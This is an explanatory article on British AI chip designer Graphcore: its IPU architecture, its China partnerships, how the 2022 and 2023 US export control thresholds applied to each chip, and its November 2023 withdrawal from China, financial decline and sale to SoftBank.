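# Graphcore's withdrawal from China under US export controls (2023)

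## Graphcore, its chips and its business in China before the withdrawal

Graphcore is a British company that designs processors for artificial intelligence. In November 2023 it stopped selling them in China, citing a change in United States export controls. A company spokesman said in the South China Morning Post's *British AI chip darling Graphcore pulls out of China* that the updated rules left it "no longer able to sell" its systems there and that it would significantly cut back its Chinese operations. Graphcore had its headquarters in Bristol and its chips came from a Taiwanese manufacturer, so the case helps show how far American rules on AI chips extend and what they can do to a small firm.

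Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded Graphcore in Bristol in 2016. The founding team had already sold one hardware business to Nvidia, the American firm whose graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the world's AI computing, and now meant to compete with Nvidia. According to Fortune's *Startup Graphcore takes on Nvidia with latest A.I. chip* (2020), there seemed to be room for a challenger. Google had designed AI chips but did not sell them, and Intel had bought several AI chip startups without getting far in the market. Graphcore's customers included hedge funds, banks and Microsoft, which had put Graphcore's chips in its Azure cloud data centres.

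A $222 million funding round in 2020 valued Graphcore at $2.8 billion, and the South China Morning Post called it a darling of the British chip industry. Graphcore raised more than $700 million in total, though its own figures differ slightly. *Graphcore Workshop for TAMU* (Tsyplikhin, 2023), a set of slides for a training session at Texas A&M University, gives a total above $710 million, while a company press release about its Singapore office gives more than $730 million. The slides, dated 3 October 2023, also list about 500 staff and offices in four countries, including China. Two weeks later, Washington published the rule that Graphcore would blame for its exit from China.

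### How an IPU works

Graphcore calls its processor an Intelligence Processing Unit, or IPU. Its unusual features are easiest to see by comparison with a GPU. To the hardware, an AI model is a very large collection of numbers and a list of calculations to do with them, and much of the work is moving the numbers to where the arithmetic happens. A GPU keeps most of them in separate memory chips beside the processor and fetches them as needed through smaller memories on the processor itself. Its cores (the units that do the arithmetic) work in groups, and every core in a group carries out the same instruction on different numbers, which is very efficient when the calculations are large and regular.

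An IPU has many small cores that run independently, each with its own memory next to it. The second-generation chip has 1,472 cores and can run 8,832 separate program threads at once, or six per core (Jin, 2022, *Graphcore launches C600 PCIe card for AI compute*). The chip has 900 megabytes of memory in total, or roughly 600 kilobytes per core. The code and data a core is working on must fit in that space, and anything it needs from elsewhere arrives as a message.

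This layout makes access fast because the numbers are stored right beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. Graphcore also argued that independent cores would handle irregular work better. Rege (2020), in *Announcing Graphcore's Global Partner Program*, claimed that the IPU had a natural advantage on "sparse" models, in which many of the numbers are zero and a processor can save time by skipping them. This was a vendor's sales argument, based partly on models that few people were running at the time.

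The IPU's on-chip memory limits the size of the model it can hold. If each number takes two bytes, 900 megabytes holds about 450 million of them, with no room left for code or intermediate results. A bigger model has to be split across several IPUs or stored partly in slower memory outside the chip. The connections between chips are therefore very important to the design, and Graphcore built dedicated ones, called IPU-Links, which carry data between processors faster than a server's ordinary expansion slots can.

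Graphcore mostly sold systems rather than loose chips. Its basic box, the IPU-Machine M2000, held four IPUs and had a list price of $32,450 in 2020. Sixteen boxes made an IPU-POD64, and Rege described configurations of up to 64,000 processors for the largest users. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *System Overview*, a guide for scientists at a US national laboratory, describes a later version of the 64-processor system. It fills one rack and has 94,208 cores, 57.6 gigabytes of memory inside the processors, and four conventional servers to handle the data. An IPU always needs an ordinary computer to direct it because, as TechRadar's *This tiny UK startup chipmaker is targeting Intel and Nvidia* pointed out, it cannot run an operating system.

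The IPU also needs Poplar, Graphcore's own software. Developers normally write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which hides the details of the hardware. Poplar treats a model written in one of these frameworks as a graph of connected operations and turns it into programs for the IPU's cores. Programmers who want more control can write for the chip directly in C++, according to Graphcore's *Overview* of one of its products. A customer coming from Nvidia had to move its models across and tune them again before it could tell whether the IPU was any better. This was an obstacle to sales, and much of what Graphcore did in China makes sense as an attempt to reduce it.

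The company released three generations of the chip before the withdrawal, and Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, manufactured all of them. The GC2, which Graphcore announced in 2017 and customers began to receive in 2018, used TSMC's 16-nanometre process. The figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller one means a newer process that fits more onto each chip. The GC200 followed in July 2020 at 7 nanometres. Graphcore also called it the Mk2, the name in most of its product literature.

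The Bow IPU of 2022 kept the GC200 processor and its 7-nanometre process. *Introducing Graphcore Bow IPU* (2022), an article by the reseller Exxact, explains that TSMC stacked a second piece of silicon on the processor to deliver its power, which let the chip run faster on less energy. Argonne's figures work out to 1,472 cores and 900 megabytes of memory for each Bow processor, the same as for the GC200. Graphcore's ties to Taiwan have outlasted its business in China. Cheng (2026), in *Welcome to Graphcore Taipei*, presents a new office there as a way to stay close to the company's manufacturing and supply chain partners.

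### Offices, partners and customers in China

Graphcore set up its Chinese headquarters in Beijing in 2019. Lu (2020) reported on Graphcore's website, in *Graphcore joins Baidu PaddlePaddle Hardware Ecosystem*, that by May 2020 the company had 20 people in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, including engineers who helped customers get their software running.

That post announced a partnership with Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. Baidu develops PaddlePaddle, a framework similar in purpose to PyTorch and used mostly in China. Without PaddlePaddle support, many Chinese developers would have had to change frameworks as well as chips to use Graphcore's hardware. In December 2021, Jin (2021) announced in *Baidu PaddlePaddle now fully supported by Graphcore IPU* that PaddlePaddle could now use IPUs for both training (building a model from data) and inference (running the finished model).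 Engineers from the two companies had tested this by running BERT-Base, a widely used language model of the time, on a 16-processor system. Jin also wrote that Graphcore could now reach more than four million PaddlePaddle users, but that figure counts Baidu's users and gives little indication of how many ever used an IPU.

Two Chinese cloud companies offered access to the hardware. In July 2020, Kingsoft Cloud launched a service that let Chinese developers try IPUs in servers from Dell and from Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Lu (2020), in *Graphcore China launches IPU Developer Cloud*, wrote that qualifying commercial customers got up to three weeks free, enough to move a model over and measure its performance, while researchers typically got about six months. In the same announcement, Toon, the chief executive, spoke of a "deep commitment to the China market". In May 2022, the cloud arm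 of Tencent, one of the country's largest internet companies, launched IPU Preview, which offered systems of four and 16 processors, including the new Bow models, as Lu (2022) described in *Graphcore and Tencent Cloud launch IPU Preview service*. The two companies said they would go on to larger deployments. The United States issued its first controls on AI chips less than five months after the launch.

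Graphcore relied on distributors to sell its machines. Digital China, Inspur and the Asian electronics distributor Macnica/Cytech were among the 16 launch partners in its worldwide reseller programme of September 2020. In April 2021 Digital China became its master distributor in China, where it was to build a network of specialist resellers and carry systems of four, 16 and 64 processors. The target industries included consumer internet, finance, healthcare, cars, education and retail. In *Graphcore poised for explosive growth in China with partner Digital China*, Lu (2021) described strong demand and promised more engineers in the country.

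It is hard to say how much of this turned into revenue, because almost all the evidence comes from Graphcore's own announcements, and the company had every reason to sound positive. Kingsoft and Tencent hosted IPUs for other people to try, Baidu adapted its software, and Digital China resold the systems, but none of the announcements gives a sales figure or names a Chinese company that had bought IPUs to run its own products. Jin claimed "tremendous uptake in China" at the end of 2021, but Graphcore's worldwide revenue fell by 46 per cent the following year, according to the South China Morning Post. China may still have been one of its better markets, and the company certainly put effort into it, but talk of explosive growth seems to have been wishful.

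### The C600 card

On 29 November 2022 Graphcore launched the C600, a card that holds a single Mk2 processor and fits into a standard server. Customers could pre-order it in China and Singapore. Graphcore later supported it only in China, the clearest sign of how much the country mattered to the company.

Jin said the card format was meant for markets where data centres vary widely in rack size and available power. A buyer without room for one of Graphcore's own boxes could put a card into a server it already had. The C600 typically used 185 watts, and one server could hold up to eight cards connected by IPU-Links. The C600 also added support for FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits instead of the more usual 16. Eight-bit numbers are less precise, but a chip can process them faster and fit more of them into its memory, which makes up for the lost precision in many trained models.

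Graphcore's launch announcement presented the card as a product for inference, whereas the technical Overview says it was designed for both training and inference. The hardware could evidently do both, and "inference card" described the market Graphcore had in mind.

Graphcore then seems to have dropped Singapore as a market for the C600. *C600 cards*, the undated index page for the product's manuals, states that the cards "are only supported in China", and it lists a data sheet and software guides in Chinese as well as English. A few cards may still have been sold elsewhere without support, but by the time of that page the C600 was in effect a product for China, and Graphcore would have little use for it without the Chinese market.

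There is little evidence that Graphcore designed the C600 to get around the first US controls on AI chips, although the card launched less than eight weeks after them. Graphcore gave a commercial reason for it, and its processor was a 2020 design with a new number format added. Nvidia, by contrast, made the A800 and H800 GPUs only for China to get around the controls.

### US export controls in outline

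Export controls are government rules on what may be sold abroad and to whom. The relevant US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods that also have military uses, along with many ordinary commercial products. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Department of Commerce, writes and administers them. The EAR set out which items need a licence, for which destinations and for which users. A licence is the bureau's permission for a particular transaction, and selling without one where the rules require it is illegal. For some goods and countries BIS nearly always refuses a licence, so the requirement may amount to a ban.

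BIS introduced controls on AI chips for China in a rule released on 7 October 2022 and tightened them in a second rule on 17 October 2023. The two rules treated Graphcore's products differently. The US government said the controls were meant to protect national security. It argued that China could use advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including nuclear ones, improve military planning and extend surveillance of its own population. The 2023 rule concentrated on data-centre chips of the kind used to train AI models. Training a large model takes large numbers of these chips working together, and they are much easier to count and stop at a border than software or expertise.

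These controls can also cover chips made outside the United States. A processor designed in Britain and manufactured in Taiwan may need an American licence for export to China if its makers used certain American technology, software or equipment.

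## Which Graphcore chips the 2022 and 2023 rules covered

By the end of 2022, Graphcore had three products to sell in China: systems with the GC200 processor, systems with the faster Bow processor, and the new C600 card. Based on their published specifications, the October 2022 rule covered none of them and the October 2023 rule covered all three. These results are calculations, because Graphcore does not appear to have published export classifications for its chips. Most of the results are well clear of the rules' thresholds, but the 2022 result for Bow depends on how one reads a single number in Graphcore's slides.

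### The October 2022 test

The EAR include a long list of controlled goods, and each entry has a code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added entry 3A090 for advanced AI chips. A chip fell under it only if it reached both of these thresholds:

- a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s);
- a processing score of at least 4,800, meaning the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

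The transfer rate is the total speed at which a chip can exchange data with other chips, over all its connections and in both directions. It excludes exchanges with ordinary working memory and traffic inside the processor. Excluding internal traffic favoured the IPU, because a Bow processor can move about 65 terabytes per second between its cores and their on-chip memory, more than a hundred times the threshold.

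Multiplying by bit length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. BIS told exporters to use the highest figures the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so datasheets are the right evidence for this test, even if real programs run more slowly.

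The 3A090 threshold was just below Nvidia's A100, a leading data-centre GPU of the time. In a slide comparing it with Bow, Graphcore listed the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and Nvidia advertised 600 GB/s for its links. A chip with equally fast arithmetic but slower links stayed outside 3A090, and Nvidia relied on this when it redesigned its GPUs for China. Such a chip fell under a lower entry, 3A991, and its maker could generally sell it to civilian customers in China without a licence.

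BIS also required a licence for less powerful chips if the exporter knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 200 petaFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, or 100 in 64-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations per second. Graphcore rated a box of four Bow processors at 0.349 petaFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, so a customer would have needed more than 570 boxes to reach the 32-bit limit. The largest system in Tencent's trial service had 16 processors, the equivalent of four boxes.

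### The October 2023 test

A year later, BIS widened the controls, explaining that some chips outside the 2022 rule could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it covered (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Exporters had also complained that the processing score was hard to calculate, partly because the 2022 rule never defined an "operation". BIS removed the transfer rate from 3A090, although it said in one of its published replies to comments that it was keeping the rate.

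The new entry relies on two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is close to the old processing score, with a firmer definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI computation consists largely of these steps. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers usually count each step as two operations, so multiplying the datasheet speed by the bit length usually gives the same result. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts, and exporters must ignore any extra speed the chip gains by skipping zeros.

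Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from getting round the controls with a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 8,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres. A manufacturer could split the design into four chips with a TPP of 2,000 each, well under 4,800, and sell the customer four times as many. Each small chip would still have a density of 10, the same as the original, and would be controlled under the density test.

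BIS sorted chips into two categories, and a chip needs to match only one row of a category to fall into it.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The first category covers the chips that worried BIS most. The second covers less powerful chips that a developer with enough money could still use in large numbers to train large AI systems. BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, and this exemption covered many gaming products. It did not help Graphcore, whose customers ran IPUs in data centres. Even the C600 was "server grade", according to Graphcore's *C600 IPU-Processor PCIe Card* (2022).

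### The results for each IPU

All three products have essentially the same processor design, and their performance differs mainly because of clock speed. Graphcore (2022) announced Bow at 350 teraFLOPS (trillion calculations per second), a 40 per cent improvement over the GC200, which puts the GC200 at 250. The company's more exact figure for a four-processor Bow machine, 1.394 petaFLOPS, works out to 348.5 teraFLOPS per chip. Graphcore rated the C600 at 280 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and 560 in 8-bit, which give the same TPP.

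For the area, the calculation uses the GC200's 823 square millimetres throughout.

| | GC200 | C600 | Bow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (teraFLOPS) | 250 | 280 | about 350 |
| TPP | 4,000 | 4,480 | about 5,600 |
| Performance density | 4.86 | 5.44 | about 6.8 |
| Transfer rate (GB/s) | up to 384 | about 190 | up to 384 |
| October 2022 rule | outside 3A090 | outside 3A090 | outside 3A090 |
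| October 2023 rule | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |

The GC200 fell below both of the 2022 rule's thresholds, for processing performance and transfer rate. Bow had a higher processing score than the A100 and stayed outside 3A090 only because its links were too slow. When BIS removed the transfer-rate threshold in 2023, Bow moved into the stricter category.

The finding that the 2022 rule did not cover Bow depends entirely on the speed of its links. In slides on the chip, Santos, a product director at Graphcore, listed ten IPU-Links "delivering 320GB/s" but did not specify whether this was the speed in one direction or the total for both. If it was the speed in one direction, the total would be 640 GB/s and the 2022 rule would have covered Bow.

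The C600's specifications make that unlikely. Its four links carry 128 GB/s in total (64 in each direction), or 32 GB/s per link. Ten links at that speed carry exactly 320 GB/s. The higher total would require Bow's links to run twice as fast as the C600's, and there is little reason to think they did. Graphcore had already given 320 GB/s in slides on what appears to be the older GC2, so the figure seems not to have changed. A full-width PCIe connection to the host server would add at most 64 GB/s, bringing both Bow and the GC200 to no more than 384 GB/s, well below 600 GB/s.

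One Graphcore document lists a single eight-lane PCIe interface for the C600 and another lists two, so the card's total transfer rate was either 160 or 192 GB/s. The 2022 test applied to the chip rather than the card, and BIS counted any speed that a chip was "programmable to have". The C600's processor may have had more links than the card used, but even with the GC200's full set, it would have reached no more than 384 GB/s.

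The 2022 rule took the bit length in a chip's processing score from the longest input or output of an operation, whereas the 2023 definition uses only the numbers being multiplied. Chips often multiply 8-bit numbers and keep the result in 16 bits. If the C600 did so, a strict reading of the 2022 text would double its score to 8,960. BIS may not have intended this, because its example treated 8-bit operations as 8-bit. The card's slow links kept it outside 3A090 under either reading.

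The 2023 results depend less on close interpretation of the rules. Bow's TPP is above 4,800, which is enough for 3A090.a at any density, so counting the area of the second piece of silicon, which delivers its power, would not change the result. The GC200 would move up to 3A090.a only if its area were below about 676 square millimetres, and the C600 only if its area were below about 757, which is 8 per cent less than the area used here. The C600's processor was an adapted GC200, so a change in size that large seems unlikely.

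The IPU's large on-chip memory also helped Graphcore by lowering the chip's performance density. BIS counts the whole area of a modern logic chip, including the parts that only store data, so the memory adds to an IPU's area without adding to its TPP. BIS does not count a GPU's separate memory chips.

### How close the C600 came to 4,800

The C600's TPP of 4,480 is 7 per cent below the threshold of 4,800. Bow's figures imply that each of its 1,472 cores performs 128 operations per clock cycle at 1.85 gigahertz. The C600 has the same number of cores but runs at 1.5 gigahertz. If its cores also perform 128 operations per cycle, it delivers about 283 teraFLOPS, in line with the datasheet, and would have reached the threshold at roughly 1.6 gigahertz.

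No source shows that this was deliberate, and Graphcore would have had little to gain from it. The 2022 rule did not apply to the GC200, whatever its processing score, because its links were too slow. A TPP of 4,800 was not enough on its own to trigger the controls until October 2023, almost a year after the C600's launch. A more ordinary explanation is that the C600 had to stay within the power limits of other companies' servers, and a faster clock would have used more power.

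The GC2, Graphcore's first chip, was probably outside 3A090 under both rules. Its speed of about 125 teraFLOPS gives a TPP of 2,000, so the 2023 rule would cover it only at a density of 3.2 or more, or an area of 625 square millimetres or less. Graphcore's slides imply more than 23 billion transistors per chip. Nvidia's V100, made on a closely related TSMC process, had 21 billion and took up 815 square millimetres, so the GC2 was almost certainly too large for the 2023 rule to cover. But it dated from 2018 and was a poor basis for rebuilding a business in China.

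### Licences and the notification exception

Both rules set a presumption of denial for AI chips going to China, meaning that BIS would refuse a licence unless there was a strong reason to grant it. This did not affect Graphcore's chips in 2022 because 3A090 did not cover them. From 17 November 2023, the presumption applied to both 3A090.a and 3A090.b. BIS also required licences for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, with a presumption of denial in many of those countries, so Graphcore would have needed a licence even to supply a Chinese customer's data centre abroad.

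The 2023 rule created one way round the licence requirement, License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing), which let exporters ship some chips after notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The exception covered some data-centre chips, although BIS introduced it in its explanatory notes under a heading about "consumer-grade" chips. The legal text excludes data-centre chips only if they fall under 3A090.a, and the entry for 3A090 expressly allows NAC for those under 3A090.b. On the calculations above, the GC200 and the C600 were eligible and Bow was not.

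To use NAC, an exporter needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment to China. It could not use NAC to sell to military users or for military purposes, and other restrictions on particular customers still applied. BIS and other agencies used the 25 days to review the sale. If they refused it, the exporter had to apply for an ordinary licence, which was subject to a presumption of denial. NAC therefore allowed Graphcore to seek approval to sell the GC200 and the C600 in China, but did not guarantee it.

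The rule's treatment of complete systems, which were most of what Graphcore sold, is less clear. A related entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain controlled chips. BIS assesses each chip separately, so four GC200s in a box do not add up to a TPP of 16,000. The 2023 text of 4A090 lists only equipment with a 3A090.a chip, which would include a Bow machine. Read literally, it leaves out a GC200 machine or a C600 card. Yet the same entry sets out when NAC is available for equipment with a 3A090.b chip, which would be pointless if 4A090 did not cover such equipment. BIS probably meant to include it, and a cautious exporter would have assumed so.

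In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its position on the less powerful chips. Its corrections rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), introduced case-by-case review under some of its controls for everything except data-centre chips in 3A090.a. BIS called the items eligible for this review "less sensitive" and said they did not warrant a presumption of denial. It also specified that a NAC notice had to include the chip's TPP, its performance density and evidence of how the maker marketed it. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2024) that BIS had still not explained what "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" meant. That hardly mattered for IPUs, which were plainly data-centre products, and Graphcore had already left China by then.

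Graphcore's statement in November 2023 that it was "no longer able to sell" its systems in China fits Bow, which needed a licence that BIS would probably have refused. The statement seems too strong for the GC200 and the C600, because on paper they were eligible for NAC. Graphcore may have classified its products differently, or it may have expected BIS to object. It may also have decided that Chinese customers would not commit to an older chip whose supply depended on Washington's approval. NAC also took effect only on 17 November, and the review of a notice filed that day would have run until 12 December, after Graphcore had announced its withdrawal.

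No public record shows that Graphcore applied for a licence or gave notice under NAC. This is only weak evidence that it did neither, because US law requires BIS to keep much of its licensing information confidential.

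## The withdrawal of November 2023 and what it cost

Graphcore was short of money before BIS published the October 2023 rule. On 4 October it filed its 2022 accounts at Companies House, the British company register, with a warning that it needed new funds to stay in business. It was talking to potential investors but had no agreement with any, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK’s Nvidia Rival, Graphcore, Needs Funds After Loss Widens* (2023). After 17 October it had to keep looking for money while one of its main markets was about to close.

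### From the London conference to the announcement

On Tuesday 24 October, a week after BIS published the rule and before it took effect, Nigel Toon said in an onstage interview at a Bloomberg conference in London that China accounted for "maybe 20 to 25%" of Graphcore's business. The figure comes from a Bloomberg report carried by AJOT, an American transport journal, which dates the remark only to October. The exact day comes from Royle (2023), *Europe could face a ‘century of humiliation’ warns CEO of Nvidia rival*, a Fortune article on the interview.

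Bloomberg also reported that Toon had described China as a potential growth market, partly because US restrictions had made it harder for Nvidia to sell there, but did not say when he had done so. The idea made sense before 17 October, when Nvidia's best chips needed a licence and Graphcore's apparently did not. It was much harder to defend afterwards, unless Toon expected Washington to allow sales of Graphcore's older chips under the notification exception.

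The rule took effect on 17 November. Bloomberg first reported the withdrawal on 22 November, according to Asia Business Daily's *NVIDIA Rival Collapsed... UK Graphcore "Withdrawing from Chinese Market"*, and a spokesman gave the South China Morning Post a statement the next day. Graphcore blamed the updated controls and said that other makers of AI hardware were in the same position. The spokesman added that all the company's top-line products fell under the new rules and that demand for AI computing was still growing elsewhere. In the statement as the press quoted it, Graphcore did not name any products or indicate whether it had applied for a licence.

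The company also declined to say how many people would lose their jobs. The Taipei Times (2023) carried Bloomberg's report that Graphcore was "laying off most of its staff and discontinuing sales in China", which could be read as meaning most of its staff worldwide. DCD, a data-centre news site, specified that the cuts affected most of the staff in China. Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, wrote that Graphcore would dismiss everyone there, but it was summarising Bloomberg and probably overstated the cuts.

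Chinese-language coverage does not seem to give the number of job losses or the severance terms either. Graphcore had 20 people in China in May 2020 and kept hiring after that. Its worldwide staff was about 500 in October 2023, so a rough guess would be a few dozen job losses in China.

### The accounts and the "going concern" warning

Accountants normally prepare a company's accounts on the assumption that it is a going concern, meaning that it will stay in business for at least the next year. This affects the figures because equipment and unsold stock are worth more to a working company than they would fetch in a closing-down sale. Directors must check each year that the assumption still holds, and disclose a "material uncertainty" if they have serious doubts. A company that discloses one may still be paying all its bills, but its survival depends on something that has not happened yet.

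Graphcore needed new funding by May 2024, DCD reported. eeNews Europe wrote that the accounts gave the deadline as the third quarter of 2023, but that quarter had already ended when Graphcore filed them, so May 2024 is more plausible. The directors expected to find the money in time, according to UKTN's *Bristol chip firm Graphcore seeks new investment as losses widen*. They also admitted that the company relied on a small number of customers and might not have the resources to support them properly. This was a particular problem because Graphcore sold an unfamiliar chip with its own software, and buyers had to trust that the company would still be there to maintain it.

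Graphcore's revenue fell by 46 per cent in 2022, from $5 million to $2.7 million, while its pre-tax loss grew by 11 per cent to $204.6 million. Operating costs were $206.8 million, according to The Stack's *Softbank gives UK AI chip maker Graphcore a soft landing*. The company ended the year with $157 million in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover about nine months of losses at the same rate.

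Graphcore had already begun to cut spending. Its headcount fell from 631 in 2021 to 494 at the end of 2022, according to Outlook Business' *SoftBank Acquires AI ChipMaker Graphcore for Undisclosed Amount*. It closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea and cut jobs in Britain and the United States. It kept its Chinese offices, so management evidently thought China was worth more than its other Asian markets.

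### How much revenue Graphcore gave up

Graphcore is not known to have published its sales in China. Applying Toon's estimate of 20 to 25 per cent to the 2022 revenue of $2.7 million gives about $0.5 million to $0.7 million a year, or some 0.3 per cent of the 2022 loss. This figure is rough because Toon was speaking in late 2023 and did not say which period he meant.

A better year for comparison would be 2023. Figures in Endole's *Graphcore Limited*, a page on a company-data site, imply revenue of about £3.1 million that year, or roughly $4 million. Toon's percentage would put China's share of that at between $0.8 million and $1 million. The conclusion would hold even if his percentage were badly wrong, because losing all of Graphcore's 2022 revenue would have added only 1.3 per cent to the loss.

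However, Toon was hoping for future sales in China, and current revenue is a poor measure of those. The October 2023 rule also covered Nvidia's China-only A800 and H800, so a foreign company whose chips remained legal to sell there would have faced much less competition from Nvidia. Graphcore lost any chance of benefiting from this.

Graphcore probably could not have gained enough from the opportunity to save itself. Its annual Chinese revenue in the 2022 calculation equalled the price of about 20 of its four-processor boxes, at the 2020 list price of $32,450. To cover its 2022 loss, it would have had to sell about 6,300 more boxes a year, even ignoring the cost of making them. Graphcore had also had a somewhat similar opportunity in the year after October 2022, when the controls blocked sales of Nvidia's best chips to China but apparently not sales of IPUs. Nvidia's A800 filled much of the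 gap, but Graphcore's worldwide revenue in 2023 was still below its 2021 level.

### What the withdrawal did to investors' confidence

The withdrawal may have hurt Graphcore's fundraising more than its sales. The company was asking investors to pay for several more years of losses, and now had to tell them that it had lost a fifth or more of its business, along with a market its chief executive had talked up. Graphcore announced no new funding between the October filing and its sale the following July.

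But investors had lost most of their faith in Graphcore well before the rule. Molten Ventures, a listed British investment firm, valued its stake at £113.5 million in 2022, £37.2 million in 2023 and £20.6 million at the end of March 2024, according to Sifted's *Graphcore investor cuts stake valuation by 45%* (2024). More than four-fifths of that fall came before October 2023. The rest came in the year of the exit from China, but the going-concern warning and the failure to raise money came in that year too, so only part of it can be due to the controls.

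The Sunday Times reported earlier in 2023 that Sequoia, one of Graphcore's best-known backers, had also written its stake down to zero. A write-down lowers an investor's own estimate of what its shares are worth but takes no cash out of the company. Sequoia's decision therefore reflected Graphcore's problems more than it caused them, although it cannot have helped Toon find new backers.

### Other causes of the decline

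Losing Microsoft did Graphcore far more damage than losing China. Microsoft signed a contract to buy IPUs in 2019, according to Techzine, and its use of them in Azure had been one of Graphcore's best advertisements. BusinessCloud writes that Microsoft stopped using them in 2020, while Sifted writes that the press reported in 2022 that a $1 billion supply deal had collapsed. Both accounts can be true if the relationship ended in 2020 and the press didn't report it until two years later. Even a small fraction of a deal that size would have been worth more than many years of Chinese sales at the level Toon described.

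Graphcore attributed the fall in its 2022 revenue to weak demand for hardware in a poor economy and to lower sales to "key strategic customers". Asia Business Daily reported that sales in China also fell sharply that year as US restrictions began, without giving figures. The first chip controls took effect on 21 October 2022, ten weeks before the end of the year, and apparently did not cover IPUs. Some Chinese buyers may have held back out of caution, but this can hardly explain much of the year's 46 per cent fall in revenue.

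Many developers did not want an IPU because of the work involved in converting their models, DCD wrote. Simon Knowles, the chief technology officer, was proud of how little the chip resembled a GPU and told the site that "the world doesn't need another Nvidia". To make IPUs easier to try, Graphcore decided to rent out computing time on its own AI cloud, but it did not have the large amount of money needed up front to build one. Former employees told Sifted that the company had made poor commercial and technical decisions and that the AI market had moved in the wrong direction for its products.

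Toon had hoped that the British government would help. In its spring 2023 budget, the government promised £900 million for public AI computing and an exascale supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations per second. Toon (2023), in *Open letter to the UK Prime Minister on investment in Exascale compute*, called this support "most welcome". Graphcore tried to win a contract to supply the supercomputer, which was planned for Bristol, its home town. It seemed a natural candidate, since the government had spoken of using British hardware and Graphcore was the country's only large designer of AI chips, but it did not win the contract. By the London interview in October, Toon was calling Britain's planned spending on computing inadequate and saying that Graphcore would "probably have it easier" in the United States.

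The export controls therefore came late in an already severe decline. They took away a modest source of revenue and made a difficult fundraising harder, but Graphcore would almost certainly have needed rescuing even without them. In July 2024, Toon instead told reporters that the company's "missing ingredient" was scale and investment. He said it had grown to 500 people while its competitors had tens of thousands working on the same problems. He also blamed British pension funds for their lack of interest in growing startups.

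### The sale to SoftBank

Graphcore got through the May 2024 deadline without announcing new funds. Endole's figures imply that it had about £54 million in the bank at the end of 2023, and by early 2024 the press was reporting that it was exploring a sale. In March, the Dutch cloud provider HyperAI sued Graphcore for breach of contract. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that owns most of the British chip designer Arm, took control of Graphcore on 11 July 2024, according to Companies House's *GRAPHCORE LIMITED*.

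Neither company disclosed the price. insideHPC's *SoftBank Acquires AI Chip Company Graphcore* (2024) cites news estimates of roughly $600 million, which would be just over a fifth of Graphcore's $2.8 billion valuation in 2020. Toon denied reports of $500 million but gave no other figure. Unnamed sources in Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) said SoftBank had paid less than the nearly $700 million investors had put in. An unconfirmed price between $500 million and $700 million would fit most of these accounts.

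Preference shareholders are paid first when a company is sold, and the price was so low that they took all of it. Toon confirmed that employees with ordinary shares or options received nothing, though he said he would get a payout himself. Alliance News reported that Molten received $26 million, close to its March valuation and a little less than the £24 million it had invested. Chrysalis, another listed fund, expected about $56 million. A Schroders trust said the sale to SoftBank brought in 22 per cent more than its latest valuation.

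### Graphcore under SoftBank

After the sale, Graphcore kept its headquarters in Bristol and had offices in Cambridge, London, Gdansk in Poland and Hsinchu in Taiwan, but none in mainland China.

Graphcore filed its 2023 accounts in October 2024. Endole's figures work out to an average of about 433 staff that year, but a cut made in late November would barely affect a yearly average, so they can't be used to estimate the number of layoffs in China. Endole's page does not split revenue by country or give the cost of closing the Chinese business.

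The next accounts cover the 15 months to March 2025, when revenue rose to £70.8 million, more than 20 times the 2023 figure. A boom in IPU sales is unlikely to explain the increase, because staff numbers fell to 342 over the same period. SoftBank may have been paying its new subsidiary for development work, a common arrangement within corporate groups, but Endole does not identify the source of the money.

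SoftBank has continued to invest. According to a CNBC story summarised by Digital Today, Graphcore issued a single share worth $457 million on 10 April 2026. A spokesperson confirmed that the money came from SoftBank, and a person familiar with the companies expected more that year. The payment was more than twice the loss that had brought Graphcore close to failure in 2022. Graphcore also announced in October 2025 that it would spend up to £1 billion on an AI campus in Bengaluru, India, and by spring 2026 it was recruiting hundreds of engineers.

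Both founders have since left their posts. Knowles resigned as a director in August 2025, and Toon announced that he would leave on 31 July 2026 (Toon, 2026, *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down*). In November 2026, Harold counted Graphcore among the established British chip companies getting a second chance, with years of experience that newer rivals lack (Harold, 2026, *Europe’s AI chip moment*). Graphcore's known expansion has been in India and Taiwan, and there is no sign that it has resumed sales in China.

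## How US export rules bind chipmakers outside the United States

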